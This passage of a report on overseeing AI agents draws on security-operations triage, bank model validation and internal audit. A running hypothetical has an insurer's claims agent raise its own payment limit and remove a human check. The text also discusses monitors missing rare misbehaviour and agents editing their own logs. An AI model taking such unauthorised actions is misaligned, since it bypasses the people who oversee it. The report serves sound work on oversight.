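| It checks only the 500 riskiest runs, which include 8 of the 10 bad ones | 17 | 44% | 2.4 |

Catching more of the bad runs hardly changes the share of alerts that are real. To raise that share, the company has to cut the number of ordinary runs that the monitor flags, either by making the monitor twenty times less likely to flag an ordinary run or by checking fewer runs. The company can start checking fewer runs immediately, but it would then miss about two more bad runs every day.

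SOC analysts already accept missing some real attacks in order to get fewer false alarms. One team told Goodall and colleagues that it had switched on every rule in a new version of its detection software and received two and a half million alerts within a couple of hours. Analysts who removed rules to reduce the number of alerts knew they were probably missing real attacks. A manager told Kokulu and colleagues that a SOC could eliminate every false positive, but only by missing some true positives.

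Somebody also has to read the 209 alerts. The specialists who traced failed runs for Zhang and colleagues needed about 27 minutes per transcript. At that pace, one day's alerts would occupy 12 people for a working day. Harmless alerts should take less time, but only if the analyst can recognise them early. Analysts also face a strong temptation to stop reading, since one who dismissed all 209 alerts unread would be right 95% of the time.

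### Correct verdicts with poor explanations

The people who sort alerts will also make mistakes. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at a security operations centre (SOC) in German-speaking Europe. They chose six cases from the SOC's past alerts and gave the analysts their normal tools and half an hour. For each case, the analysts had to say whether the alert indicated a real security problem, and why.

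The analysts were right in 60 of 72 judgements, or 83%. Four of the six cases were false positives, so an analyst who called every case harmless would still have scored 67%. On the two real problems, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 judgements.

If a first tier of similar ability sorted the 209 agent alerts, it would pass on about 37, a fifth of them real, and dismiss two bad runs a day. The second tier would have less than a fifth as many cases to read, and each would be over four times as likely to be real as an unsorted alert. A test of 12 people on six cases can't establish these rates, though, and agents' transcripts may be harder to judge than network logs.

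Only 22 of the 60 correct judgements came with a correct explanation. In one case, software developers had set off an alert by doing something that a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven of the 12 analysts recognised the activity as harmless, but only one correctly explained why. Some admitted that it had simply felt normal. For an alert about a suspected botnet (a group of hijacked computers), some gave only the alert's name as their reason.

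Several analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the database of machines. Experience didn't guarantee good reasoning, and one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest. The three best performers came from different backgrounds, but all of them compared several sources before deciding.

The test may be somewhat unfair to the analysts, since people often know more than they can write down in five minutes. Moosmann and colleagues also rejected answers such as "everything is normal", which a busy colleague might accept. An analyst who dismisses a harmless alert for a bad reason does little immediate harm to the SOC.

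A finding about an agent is different because it includes the cause. If an analyst correctly reports that something is wrong with the insurer's payments but blames a stolen password, the response team will look for an intruder and issue a new password, and the agent will carry on, using the new password. The SOC should therefore record its evidence along with its verdict, so that an engineer or a claims manager can see which parts of the verdict are guesses.

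### What SOCs reward

Sundaramurthy and colleagues had an anthropologist train five students with computer science backgrounds, who then took jobs in security operations centres to find out what the work is like. Over four years, the students worked in two centres at universities and three at companies. They expected urgent teamwork and creative problem-solving, but mostly found boredom. The first student burned out within weeks. His job was to search 70 gigabytes of daily logs to work out when and where malware had appeared. He did this for at least 15 events a day, and each took about ten minutes.

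The researchers trace burnout to a conflict between protecting the organisation and justifying the SOC's budget. The SOC justifies its budget with figures such as the number of tickets closed, so an analyst who spends an afternoon on one puzzling alert looks less productive than one who closes 20 easy ones. An alert about an agent misbehaving through a valid account is likely to be puzzling.

Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn (2025), in *Human Performance in Security Operations*, trace scientific research on burnout in cybersecurity back to this team's work in 2015. About a third of the 19 people they surveyed showed signs of high burnout. But 18 of the 19 were chief information security officers, so the survey provides little evidence about the analysts who do triage.

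Managers and analysts disagree about whether their SOC's measures are any good. Half the analysts who discussed this with Kokulu and colleagues thought the measures were poor, compared with a tenth of the managers. Managers were also more likely to say their SOC had too little automation (78%, compared with 33% of analysts). These percentages come from only eight analysts and ten managers, not all of whom answered every question. Still, a company that relies on its SOC to oversee agents should ask the analysts, and not only their manager, how carefully they read the alerts.

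When a tool makes a task easier, managers may assign it to someone who lacks the expertise to judge the results. Sundaramurthy and colleagues built a tool that cut the search for malware from ten minutes to ten seconds. The SOC's manager saw how easy it was to use and told a compliance analyst to handle malware as well, although this was outside his job and his expertise. The team then adapted the tool so that he could use it. If an AI assistant summarised agents' transcripts, a manager might similarly ask someone without the expertise to judge the agents' behaviour.

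Moosmann and colleagues banned AI assistants from their test because the SOC they studied did not routinely use them. Other companies are building such assistants. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, the security chief of the financial technology company Infineo, describes agents that sort other agents' work and suggest whom a human reviewer should call or what to ask. Garcia worries less about agents manipulating reviewers than about reviewers who have seen so much acceptable work that they approve everything. He gives no results for his own system. Such an assistant could help analysts find existing information, which was their main difficulty in the test, but it could not find the claims department's exception, because nobody has written it down.

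### When the account belongs to an agent

Much of what SOCs do would also work for AI agents. SOCs sort alerts quickly, investigate them slowly, and take temporary measures to gain time. But three of their practices depend on there being an intruder.

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) look for signs that an account is in the wrong hands, such as a login from an unknown address. An agent uses its own valid credentials, so there may be no such signs. Employees who misuse their access pose a similar problem, but analysts can ask them for an explanation. The nearest equivalent for an agent is its transcript, which helps only if the analyst is allowed to open it. The analysts in the field study often lacked access to much more ordinary records.

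Another is to relax once a control has blocked the attempt. One of the weakest performers in the test by Moosmann and colleagues explained a verdict by saying "action was prevented, it is OK". That may be good enough for a crude attack from outside, because the attacker will probably move on to another target. But if the payment system stops the insurer's agent from raising the limit, the agent is still running, and the same model may be running in the travel-claims department, where nothing would stop it. The analyst should report the blocked attempt as evidence about the model.

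SOCs also compare an event with what is usual for that account, machine or time of day. This can work for an agent that does one job, such as matching invoices. It works badly for a general-purpose agent that repairs software in the morning and books travel in the afternoon, because what is normal depends on the task. Deleting a folder may be the purpose of one run and a serious error in the next. General-purpose agents vary even more than people do, and one lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that machine-learning detectors already raise many false alarms because people don't do the same thing every day.

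An alert about an agent should include the wording of the request and the names of the person who made it and someone in the department who can say what the task allowed. With that information, a security operations centre can sort the alerts, but it would still need help to judge whether an agent misbehaved.

### Two guides that add people to the team

Official guidance on incident response still starts from attacks. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, May 2026) sets out how NIST might revise its main guide. Nelson lists three roles that AI can play in an incident: a target, a deceiver, or a tool that makes an attacker or a defender more powerful. An agent that breaks a rule unprompted during its ordinary work fits none of these roles.

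CoSAI's framework adapts each familiar stage of incident response to AI. Before an incident, the operator lists every model in use, with its owner, data and risks. To contain an incident, the operator can disable the model's tools, return to an earlier version or require human approval. The operator tests the model again before returning it to service.

CoSAI's sample table of roles adds an AI engineer, legal and compliance staff, and communications staff to the usual incident commander. The engineer investigates, does the work of declaring an incident, and takes the model offline after consulting legal staff. This is better than calling the engineer only after the SOC has failed to resolve the problem on its own.

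But the framework's criteria for triage are severity, how far the damage could spread, exposure to regulators and the effect on customers. All of these concern consequences, and none covers whether the task allowed the action. The framework's incident types include unexpected outputs and declining accuracy, but all six playbooks in its sample library are for attacks, such as poisoned training data, prompt injection and the abuse of stolen credentials. If the insurer's SOC followed the prompt injection playbook, it would look for planted instructions, find none, and have no playbook for what to do next.

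In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, starts from accidents rather than attacks. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. This percentage is a poor guide to what agents will do, because nearly all of the incidents predate today's agents and companies may keep successful attacks quiet. Still, it suggests that a response team trained only to look for attackers will often look for the wrong thing.

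Brennen also points out that understanding why an AI system failed can take weeks. In-Q-Tel therefore recommends that every system have a short-term plan, made before it goes into use, for containing it while a failure is investigated. It also lists nine topics for an organisation's policy, including who takes part in the response, who makes decisions, how to reproduce and verify an incident, and when to keep watching rather than step in. It leaves each organisation to decide who fills these roles.

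The insurer's containment plan might fit on one page. Human handlers would take over the claims queue, somebody would reset the limit to $500, and the engineer would keep a copy of the transcript. The page should also include the claims manager's phone number.

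## How banks check models: competence, incentives and influence

Model validators at large banks examine a system before the bank relies on it and can send it back, whereas a security operations centre often first encounters a system after something has gone wrong with it.

For 15 years American banks organised their model checks around *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance in 2011 and replaced it with a shorter text in April 2026. The old text explains much more fully what makes a reviewer effective.

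### What counted as a model

The two regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates, so a bank's model need not involve AI. Examples include a formula for the chance that a borrower will default and a method for valuing a bond that nobody has traded recently. A model could use expert opinion as an input, as long as its output was a number.

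The insurer's claims agent doesn't fit this definition well, because it produces payments rather than estimates. A credit-scoring model may give a lending officer a score and leave the decision to the officer. The claims agent makes the decision and then acts on it, so there is no natural point at which a person could disagree before the payment is made.

The regulators' idea of model risk fits agents better. They said a model could cause harm because it contained errors, or because it was sound but misused, for instance outside the environment its developers designed it for. An agent that checks ordinary claims well might go wrong when the claims department tells it to clear a backlog after a storm. A validator would then want to know what the agent did and who had tested it for that job.

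### Who built, checked and approved a model

The business unit that used a model normally owned it. The owner was accountable for the model's performance and had to make sure that validators examined it and heard about any changes. Developers built and documented the model. Validators were generally not supposed to be responsible for developing or using it.

Control staff managed the reviews and had the authority to restrict a model's use. If validation exposed significant deficiencies, the regulators expected the bank not to use the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. Control staff could temporarily exempt a model from the usual validation, but that power had to be subject to other checks, such as deadlines and limits on the model's use. Internal audit assessed whether the whole arrangement worked, without repeating the validators' tests.

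At the insurer, the claims manager would be the owner and the engineer would be the developer. Nobody had the job of validating the agent or restricting its use. Before the storm, a validator who asked why the agent needed each of its tools might have noticed that it could edit the payment settings. The engineer was badly placed to notice because they had opened that permission for a test and then forgotten about it.

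Many companies will not have built the model inside their agent, and banks have the same problem with models they buy. The regulators expected the seller to supply test results and explain the product's limitations, but the bank still had to validate its own use of it. If the bank couldn't see the code, it could rely more on changing the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of other models. A company can test its agent in both ways without seeing inside the model.

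### How validation worked

The Federal Reserve and OCC divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To judge conceptual soundness, a validator reads the developers' documents, asks why they chose this theory and these variables, and considers the alternatives. The validator also checks that the data resemble the bank's own customers or markets. In sensitivity analysis, the validator changes an input slightly and measures how much the output changes. If an extra $100 of annual income halved a borrower's estimated risk of default, the model would probably be unstable. The validator also tries extreme inputs to help find where the model stops working.

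Monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Process verification covers the data going in, the code, and who can change the code. The regulators called spreadsheets and other tools that users build for themselves "particularly prone to model risk". Benchmarking compares the model's output with that of another model, though a close match may make the bank too confident in its model. Validators also study overrides, when an employee ignores or reverses the model's output. If employees do this often, or if their changes consistently improve the results, the model probably needs more work.

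Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. One form of it, back-testing, makes that comparison for a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The regulators' example was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a bank might lose on its investments over a given time.

Suppose a trading desk has a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 95% level, meaning the bank expects the desk to lose more than $10 million on one day in 20. Now suppose an error in a formula halves the figure to $5 million. If the desk's daily results are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, its losses will exceed the new figure on about one day in five. Over 20 trading days, a validator would see about four such losses instead of one. A validator who investigates after three would catch the faulty model 81% of the time and raise a false alarm about a sound model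 8% of the time.

So back-testing can find the error, but it takes a month, during which traders may add to their positions. Someone who compared the formula with the developers' intended calculation could find the same error before the first trade. But that comparison wouldn't reveal a problem if the intended calculation itself described the market poorly. The regulators concluded that a single test is rarely enough.

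### Three conditions for effective challenge

The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", which they said depended on a combination of incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who lacks any one of these can still approve a model, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviewer found nothing wrong or was afraid to object.

*Incentives* are about whether a reviewer has reason to find and report faults. The regulators thought these were stronger when reviewers worked separately from developers, and when pay and company culture rewarded criticism. They accepted that developers and users might do some of the validation best, provided that an independent person reviewed their work and did further validation. If the insurer asked the engineer who had left the permission open to investigate the 40 payments, the engineer could supply essential facts, but somebody else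 should check the conclusion.

A model's users know the work, but they too have poor incentives. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, users concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay, and may keep quiet about a problem if fixing it would be expensive or hurt their business. The regulators also said that users are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them, and may think a model is safe because its results have been good so far. The claims manager had a backlog, and the agent cleared it. If all 40 claims had been valid, the manager would have had little reason to ask how the agent had paid them so quickly.

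*Competence* meant both technical skill and "a significant degree of familiarity" with the business that used the model. The regulators wanted each validator to have both the domain knowledge and the modelling knowledge that the insurer found in two different employees. A validator without enough of either would have to rely on the developer's account. The regulators considered developers an important source of information, but not an objective one or the only one a validator should use.

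Incompetence is harder to spot than a conflict of interest, which may be visible on an organisation chart. The analysts Moosmann and colleagues tested usually reached the right verdict but usually couldn't explain it correctly, so a manager who counted correct verdicts would have rated them highly. Bank validators have to write reports describing what they reviewed and the model's limitations, which at least gives a more knowledgeable colleague something to criticise.

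*Influence* is the power to get a model changed. It comes from explicit authority, standing within the organisation and support from senior managers. Target's security team in Bangalore seems to have had the competence to recognise the malware alert and a reason to report it, but the colleagues who received its warning did nothing.

The regulators suggested testing influence by looking for a pattern of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or the way it used one. An operator could do the same for agents by counting how often a reviewer's objection led it to remove a permission, rewrite an instruction or withdraw an agent. A count of zero could mean that the agents were faultless, but that would be hard to believe after a year and several hundred reviews.

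### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. A trader in the bank's chief investment office had built a position so large that the affair became known as the "London Whale". The bank had recently installed a new value-at-risk (VaR) model for the office's portfolio. According to the magazine CFO, a risk committee approved the model, which underestimated the risk of loss.

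The bank appointed a task force of its own managers to find out what had happened. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the task force found that a formula error in a spreadsheet used to calculate VaR had lowered the result. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had published their warning about spreadsheets the year before the losses. It seems that either nobody who approved the model had compared the formula with what it was meant to calculate, or somebody had and missed the mistake.

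Users were also unlikely to report this kind of error. An understated VaR makes a position look safer than it is, which suits a trader who wants to hold it or add to it. If the mistake had doubled the figure instead, someone in the office would presumably have complained within days.

The task force's other findings, as reported by CFO, relate to all three of the regulators' conditions. Some risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices, a failure of incentives and probably of influence. The office lacked the staff and structure to manage this kind of derivative. Its chief risk officer, appointed in early 2012, "was learning the role" while the traders were building the positions that caused the losses. The office's risk committee met infrequently, so a risk manager would have had few formal chances to object.

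These findings mostly describe the people who oversaw the office's risks, not the person who checked the spreadsheet. They don't prove that a better reviewer would have caught the error, but they do suggest that nobody was ready to catch it afterwards. A confident and experienced chief risk officer might have wondered why the estimated risk was so low for such a large position, while a newcomer had less to compare it with.

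The bank lost the $6 billion on the trades themselves, and the task force gave the spreadsheet only part of the blame. A correct VaR would have given managers an earlier reason to stop the trades, but they could have ignored it. Senior managers in the chief investment office halted the trading in March 2012, when the position was already enormous.

The investigation also raised a question about incentives. In *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013), the journalist Stephen Gandel called the task force's work an "inside job". The task force's report said its views of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached", which Gandel thought might well be flattery. People who work for a chief executive have a reason to judge him gently, whether or not that influenced this report.

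But the insiders were of some use. A US Senate investigation's report of about 300 pages, published in March 2013, also described failures in the bank's risk management. In January the bank had agreed to consent orders, which are binding settlements, with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. JPMorgan Chase said in a filing that many of the actions the orders required were consistent with recommendations from its task force and a board committee. The bank had an interest in saying so, but the regulators could easily have contradicted it.

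The task force disclosed an embarrassing spreadsheet error and admitted that risk managers had felt unable to speak up. Critics were more doubtful about how it treated the bank's top executive. Similarly, an operator's own staff may be quite able to establish what an AI agent did and which control failed, but much less reliable in judging whether the executive who insisted on deploying it was responsible.

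### What the regulators changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion. Orrick adds that the industry and, in recent comments, the OCC have said that people were applying the old guidance more rigidly than the regulators intended, especially at small banks.

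Effective challenge survives in fewer words, as the table shows.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What a model is | A quantitative method that uses theory to turn data into estimates | Only a complex method of this kind, and not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Reviewers' incentives | Separation from developers, suitable pay and a culture that encourages questions | Enough independence to stay objective |
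| Reviewers' competence | Technical skill and significant familiarity with the business | Appropriate expertise |
| Reviewers' influence | Explicit authority, stature and support from senior managers | Organisational standing and influence |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Varies with the model |
| AI agents | No mention | Out of scope |

Replacing "incentives" with "independence" loses something, because a validator may sit in a separate department, with no stake in the model, and still know that managers promote people who approve things quickly. The new text mentions conflicts of interest and misaligned incentives between departments, but doesn't cover how banks should pay or promote reviewers. It also drops the explicit expectation that validators know the business. "Appropriate expertise" could include such knowledge, but a bank in a hurry could read it as meaning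 only mathematics.

Orrick sees a notable shift in the statement that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. The change may be smaller than it looks, because under the 2011 text banks were already expected to judge independence "by actions and outcomes" and could let developers do some of the work. The new text drops most of the detail about how to protect reviewers, such as giving them explicit authority to challenge developers and take findings to more senior people.

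The new guidance also says that validation generally takes place before first use, but that an "urgent business need" may justify using a model earlier, with extra attention to its limitations. The exception is realistic, but reviewers are likely to be under the most pressure when it applies. If a claims department with a storm backlog could declare an urgent need for its own agent, it could use the agent before validation just when the agent most needed checking.

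The new definition would probably still have covered JPMorgan's spreadsheet. The regulators exclude "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", but a VaR calculation applies statistical theory, even if somebody does it in a spreadsheet. Verifying the computer code is the check most likely to find a wrong formula, but, as Orrick notes, the new text no longer discusses it in any detail.

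A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope, so the guidance could cover only part of a system. For example, a bank's agent might read loan applications, enter the applicants' incomes into a credit-scoring model and send out offers. The guidance would cover the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent entered the wrong income, the validated model would work correctly but score the applicant on false information.

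Under the same footnote, banks' existing risk management and governance should still guide their controls on anything the guidance leaves out, including agents. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, even on the models it covers, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents.

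*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, supports removing a framework that doesn't suit agents but objects to removing it without a replacement. It predicts that bank examiners will ask about effective challenge anyway. It also proposes testing whether a bank can name, without making a phone call, the person accountable for each agent in its critical business processes. The insurer would have failed this test because the claims manager gave the agent its work, the engineer controlled its permissions, and neither knew enough about the other's part.

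In SR 11-7, issued in 2011, regulators asked banks to consider how models depend on one another and to test how one model's results affect others that use them. American Banker is therefore only partly right that the guidance governed individual models with named owners. It contrasts these with agents, which it says work in networks where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and errors spread. The earlier models passed numbers along routes that somebody had designed, but agents can pass each other instructions and may choose which tools and other agents to use, so a validator may not be able to map the network in advance.

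### Can checks before use help to judge conduct afterwards?

Validation would make some findings about agents much easier to reach. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted developers to begin with a clear statement of a model's purpose, and wanted banks to keep an inventory listing each model's intended use, any restrictions on it and the people responsible. If the insurer's inventory had listed the agent's intended use as preparing claims for payment, and had listed a restriction against changing payment settings, it would have taken a minute to establish whether the agent exceeded its task, and nobody could have suspected the manager of inventing the rule afterwards.

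Validators also have methods for finding causes. When results fall outside the range a model predicted, they ask whether the model omitted something important, its developers specified it wrongly, or the difference was due to chance. The engineer's reruns without the old case note are a kind of sensitivity analysis. A validator would know to decide beforehand how many runs to do and what result would count as evidence, which makes it harder to stop as soon as the answer is convenient.

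An insurer could study overrides of its agent's decisions in almost the same way that banks study overrides of their models. If claims handlers reverse the agent's decisions on water damage twice as often as its decisions on theft, the insurer has found a weakness before anyone needs to allege misconduct. This depends on handlers recording why they reversed a decision, and on the agent leaving them the chance to reverse it. The agent removed that chance for every claim up to $5,000 when it raised the payment limit.

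However, validators judge a model's overall performance, while a finding about an agent concerns a single run. The regulators wrote that back-testing is meant to test "the model, not individual forecast values". A loss greater than VaR on a single day is not evidence of a bad model, because a good model predicts that such days will occur. If the agent raised the limit once in 10,000 runs, a validator might report excellent performance, but in that one run the agent would still have removed a human check that it had no authority to remove.

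Rare misconduct is also hard to find in advance. Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose agents misbehave in 10 of every 10,000 runs, has a validator test them on 300 typical tasks before it deploys them. There is a 74% chance that the validator will see no misbehaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the validator would need about 3,000 runs. One person would need about eight months to read 3,000 transcripts at 27 minutes each, the time specialists needed to trace failed runs.

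An automatic monitor could reduce the reading, and a good validator would choose difficult tasks over typical ones, but someone has to think of those tasks first. A test with a large backlog, a low payment limit and an editable setting would probably have exposed the insurer's agent quickly. That combination was one of thousands the validator might have tried before the storm, and it became obvious only afterwards, so validators may well be more useful in an investigation than at the approval stage.

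Validators are less useful on security. They know how to check whether the code is correct and who can alter it, but neither version of the guidance covers how to recognise an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a repair estimate. They would also have to ask the claims department about its unwritten exception.

Validators are therefore good candidates for part of the work. They can supply the statement of purpose and test records, and design reruns that help show whether an action came from the model. But whether the action was acceptable also depends on the request's wording, the department's customs and any evidence of an attack.

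The validator who approved the agent should not lead that work. A finding that the agent misbehaved may imply that the original review missed something, so that validator has a stake in the answer. The bank regulators wanted validators to have no stake in whether a model proved valid, and the same reasoning applies when a model they approved later does something strange. The insurer could ask a second validator to run the new tests and have the first one explain the old ones.

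## How internal auditors judge work outside their own expertise

Bank validators can challenge a model's developers, but they are still part of the bank's management. Internal auditors answer to the board of directors, and they often examine departments whose work they couldn't do themselves, so their profession has had to write rules for auditors who don't fully understand the work they audit.

### The three lines

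The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, divides responsibility for an organisation's risks into three lines. According to its *Statements of Position*, the IIA published the current version of this Three Lines Model on July 8, 2026.

The first line is the managers who own a risk and run the controls on it. Second-line staff provide specialised expertise, monitoring and challenge. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board an independent opinion on whether the other arrangements work. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that internal auditors may also advise managers, but may not take over their responsibilities or decisions.

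At the insurer, the claims manager and the engineer who installed the agent are in the first line. A model validator, if the insurer had one, would be in the second. The security operations centre is harder to place because information security teams both operate controls and challenge other people's, as the risk-management commentator Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. He doubts the three lines model helps a board decide anything, because so many functions now fit the second-line definition.

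Marks is right that a company can't use the model to decide which department should judge an agent, but it can use the model to spot when one person is doing two jobs. If a security analyst writes the rule that should have caught the change to the payment limit, and then reports on whether the insurer's monitoring was adequate, the analyst is judging their own work. In the version of the model that it replaced in July, the IIA explained that the lines describe roles rather than departments, and that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to.

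### What internal auditors can see, and why they don't run it

Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the head of internal audit, called the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board. The board authorises their appointment and removal, and should meet them at least once a year without managers present. For everyday administration, the chief audit executive often reports to a senior manager, preferably the chief executive.

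The IIA also expects the board and senior managers to give auditors unrestricted access to the records, people and property they need. An auditor at the insurer could read the claim files, the access log and the transcript, and interview the people who had each seen only one of these records. Managers can still obstruct an auditor by answering slowly or cutting the audit budget, and the IIA lists both as threats to independence.

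Auditors don't run what they audit because they would then have to judge their own decisions. An auditor who had set a $500 payment limit, for example, would have a reason to conclude that it was sensible. The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Internal audit also shouldn't be responsible for switching agents off, because it may later need to assess whether somebody used that power properly.

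An audit compares what happened with a set of criteria. For the IIA, these include established practices, expectations based on a control's design, and procedures that nobody has formally documented. An auditor could therefore use the claims department's unwritten storm exception, or the obvious purpose of requiring a second signature on large invoices. If the existing criteria are inadequate, the auditor has to identify better ones with the board or senior managers.

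This discussion is useful for deciding whether an agent exceeded its task, but after an incident a manager may remember a generous exception if they want to clear the agent, or a strict rule if they want to blame it. The auditor should look for evidence from before the incident, such as cases where handlers raised the limit during earlier storms.

Auditors more often examine processes than single events. In a typical audit of the insurer, they might find that nobody reviews agents' permissions after installation, without judging whether the agent misbehaved. But the IIA allows a company to include investigations in internal audit's work, so the board could ask the auditors to investigate the 40 payments. Some companies have no internal auditors to ask, since many organisations are not legally required to employ them.

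### When the audit team lacks a skill

The IIA requires individual auditors to take on only work for which they have the necessary skills or can acquire them. The chief audit executive must make sure that the team as a whole, rather than each auditor, has the skills for the work in its charter, or must obtain those it lacks.

If the audit team lacks a skill, the chief audit executive can train an existing auditor, hire someone, contract with an outside firm or rely on another group that has already done the checking. They can also borrow an expert from elsewhere in the organisation as a "guest auditor". If none of this works, they must tell the board and senior managers how the shortage affects the audit plan. They may have to reduce the scope of an audit, for example to cover the agent's permissions but not the cause of its behaviour.

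A guest auditor is an attractive option for a company that already employs machine-learning engineers. However, the 12-month rule would bar the engineer who installed the insurer's agent from the role. Someone from another engineering team could do it, though they might hesitate to criticise a colleague they expect to work with soon. A small company may have only one engineer who understands agents, and would then have to find someone from outside the company.

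A chief audit executive who relies on another provider's work must document the reasons for doing so and remains responsible for the audit's conclusions. Auditors therefore can't base a finding that an agent misbehaved only on an engineer's word. The IIA wants enough evidence for a prudent, informed and competent person to repeat the work and reach the same conclusion.

The evidence must also be reliable, which is harder to establish when it comes from the system under investigation. The IIA considers information more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly, when another source confirms it, and when it comes from a system with effective controls. If the agent had permission to edit its own logs, they would be weak evidence until the auditor had compared them with a record the agent couldn't change. If an important record no longer exists, the auditor must consider whether to report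 its absence as a separate problem.

### How financial auditors rely on a specialist

Auditors of financial statements, who come from outside firms, have a more detailed procedure for relying on specialists. Their opinion on a company's accounts may depend on fields such as property valuation. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued *International Standard on Auditing 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert* (ISA 620). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its *AS 1210* covers specialists whom an audit firm hires from outside.

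Suppose a company values its office building at $20 million. The auditor hires a property valuer, who divides the annual rent of $1 million by the 5% return that buyers of similar buildings expect. If buyers expected 6%, the building would be worth only $16.7 million. The auditor lacks the expertise to choose the percentage, but can still check the valuer's work in several ways.

ISA 620 requires the auditor to understand enough about the specialist's field to define the work and evaluate the result. When a specialist values a building, the auditor needs to know that the value depends on the rent and the expected return, and that a small change in the return greatly affects the value. This requires much less knowledge than valuing the building.

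The auditor then assesses the valuer. The IAASB (2026) distinguishes competence, the nature and level of someone's expertise, from capability, their ability to use it in the circumstances. An excellent valuer with only an afternoon to inspect ten buildings is competent but not capable of doing the job properly. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider a specialist's qualifications, experience with that type of work and professional reputation.

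The auditor separately assesses the valuer's objectivity by asking whether the valuer has a financial interest in the company, does other work for it or has personal ties to its managers. Someone who helped prepare the original valuation may be too involved to check it.

For accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, the IAASB explicitly bars auditors from using the work of an expert who lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or whose objectivity is under threats that the auditor can't reduce to an acceptable level. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), the old standard only implied this ban, and the board wanted auditors to apply it more consistently. During the consultation, some respondents asked the board to clarify that auditors could still use safeguards against a conflict of interest, especially where experts are scarce.

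The PCAOB also tells auditors not to use insufficiently skilled specialists. If a relationship with the company affects a specialist's objectivity, however, the auditor must either do more checking or find someone else. The less objective the specialist, the more evidence the auditor needs. This seems sensible, because checking the leases can compensate for a valuer's bias but not for an inability to value buildings.

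Before the work starts, the auditor and the valuer agree on its scope, what the report will contain, and who will test the data, assumptions and methods. Otherwise, the auditor might assume that the valuer had checked the rent when the valuer had only used the company's figure.

When the valuer's report arrives, the auditor tests its inputs by comparing the rent with the signed leases. The auditor tests the main assumption by asking why the valuer chose 5% and looking at recent sales. The auditor also considers whether the result fits the other evidence. A value of $20 million would look odd if the company had just turned down an offer of $30 million, or if half the offices were empty.

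Finally, the auditor decides whether the work supports the figure in the accounts. If it doesn't, the auditor must investigate further or ask the valuer to do so. The PCAOB's examples of warning signs include a report with disclaimers that limit its use and a specialist with no reasonable basis for an important assumption.

### Relying on an engineer to read a transcript

Suppose the insurer's board asks internal audit whether the agent misbehaved. The auditor understands payment controls and fraud but has never read an agent's transcript. ISA 620 and AS 1210 do not apply to this investigation, but the auditor could follow the procedure they set out.

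Even in a financial audit, AS 1210 might not cover a machine-learning engineer. The PCAOB regards information technology as a specialised area of accounting and auditing, so it places IT specialists under its rules for supervising the audit team. An engineer who examines payment software might well count as an IT specialist. But the PCAOB's reasoning fits the review of access logs and payment settings better than it fits judgements about why a language model acted as it did. An audit manager supervising an engineer's reading of a transcript may not know enough to correct it.

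The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) separates specialists who work for the company from those the audit firm employs or hires. The engineer who installed the agent resembles a company specialist, so the auditor can ask them for facts but should have someone else interpret the transcript.

The auditor should ask how much experience the engineer has in tracing agents' failures, because someone who is good at training models may have little practice at this. A good answer would include past diagnoses that later evidence confirmed or refuted. Professional qualifications won't help much, since the field has few recognised ones. Even the experts who traced failed runs for Zhang and colleagues doubted some of their own labels, so the auditor should worry about an engineer who is never unsure. The engineer also needs the complete transcript, enough time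 and a safe copy of the payment system.

Whether the agent misbehaved is too broad a question for the engineer, who doesn't know what the claims department allowed. The auditor could instead ask the engineer whether any message or document contained an instruction for the agent to raise the limit, and whether the payment system received the same command that the model had sent. The claims manager and the security analyst can answer the remaining questions.

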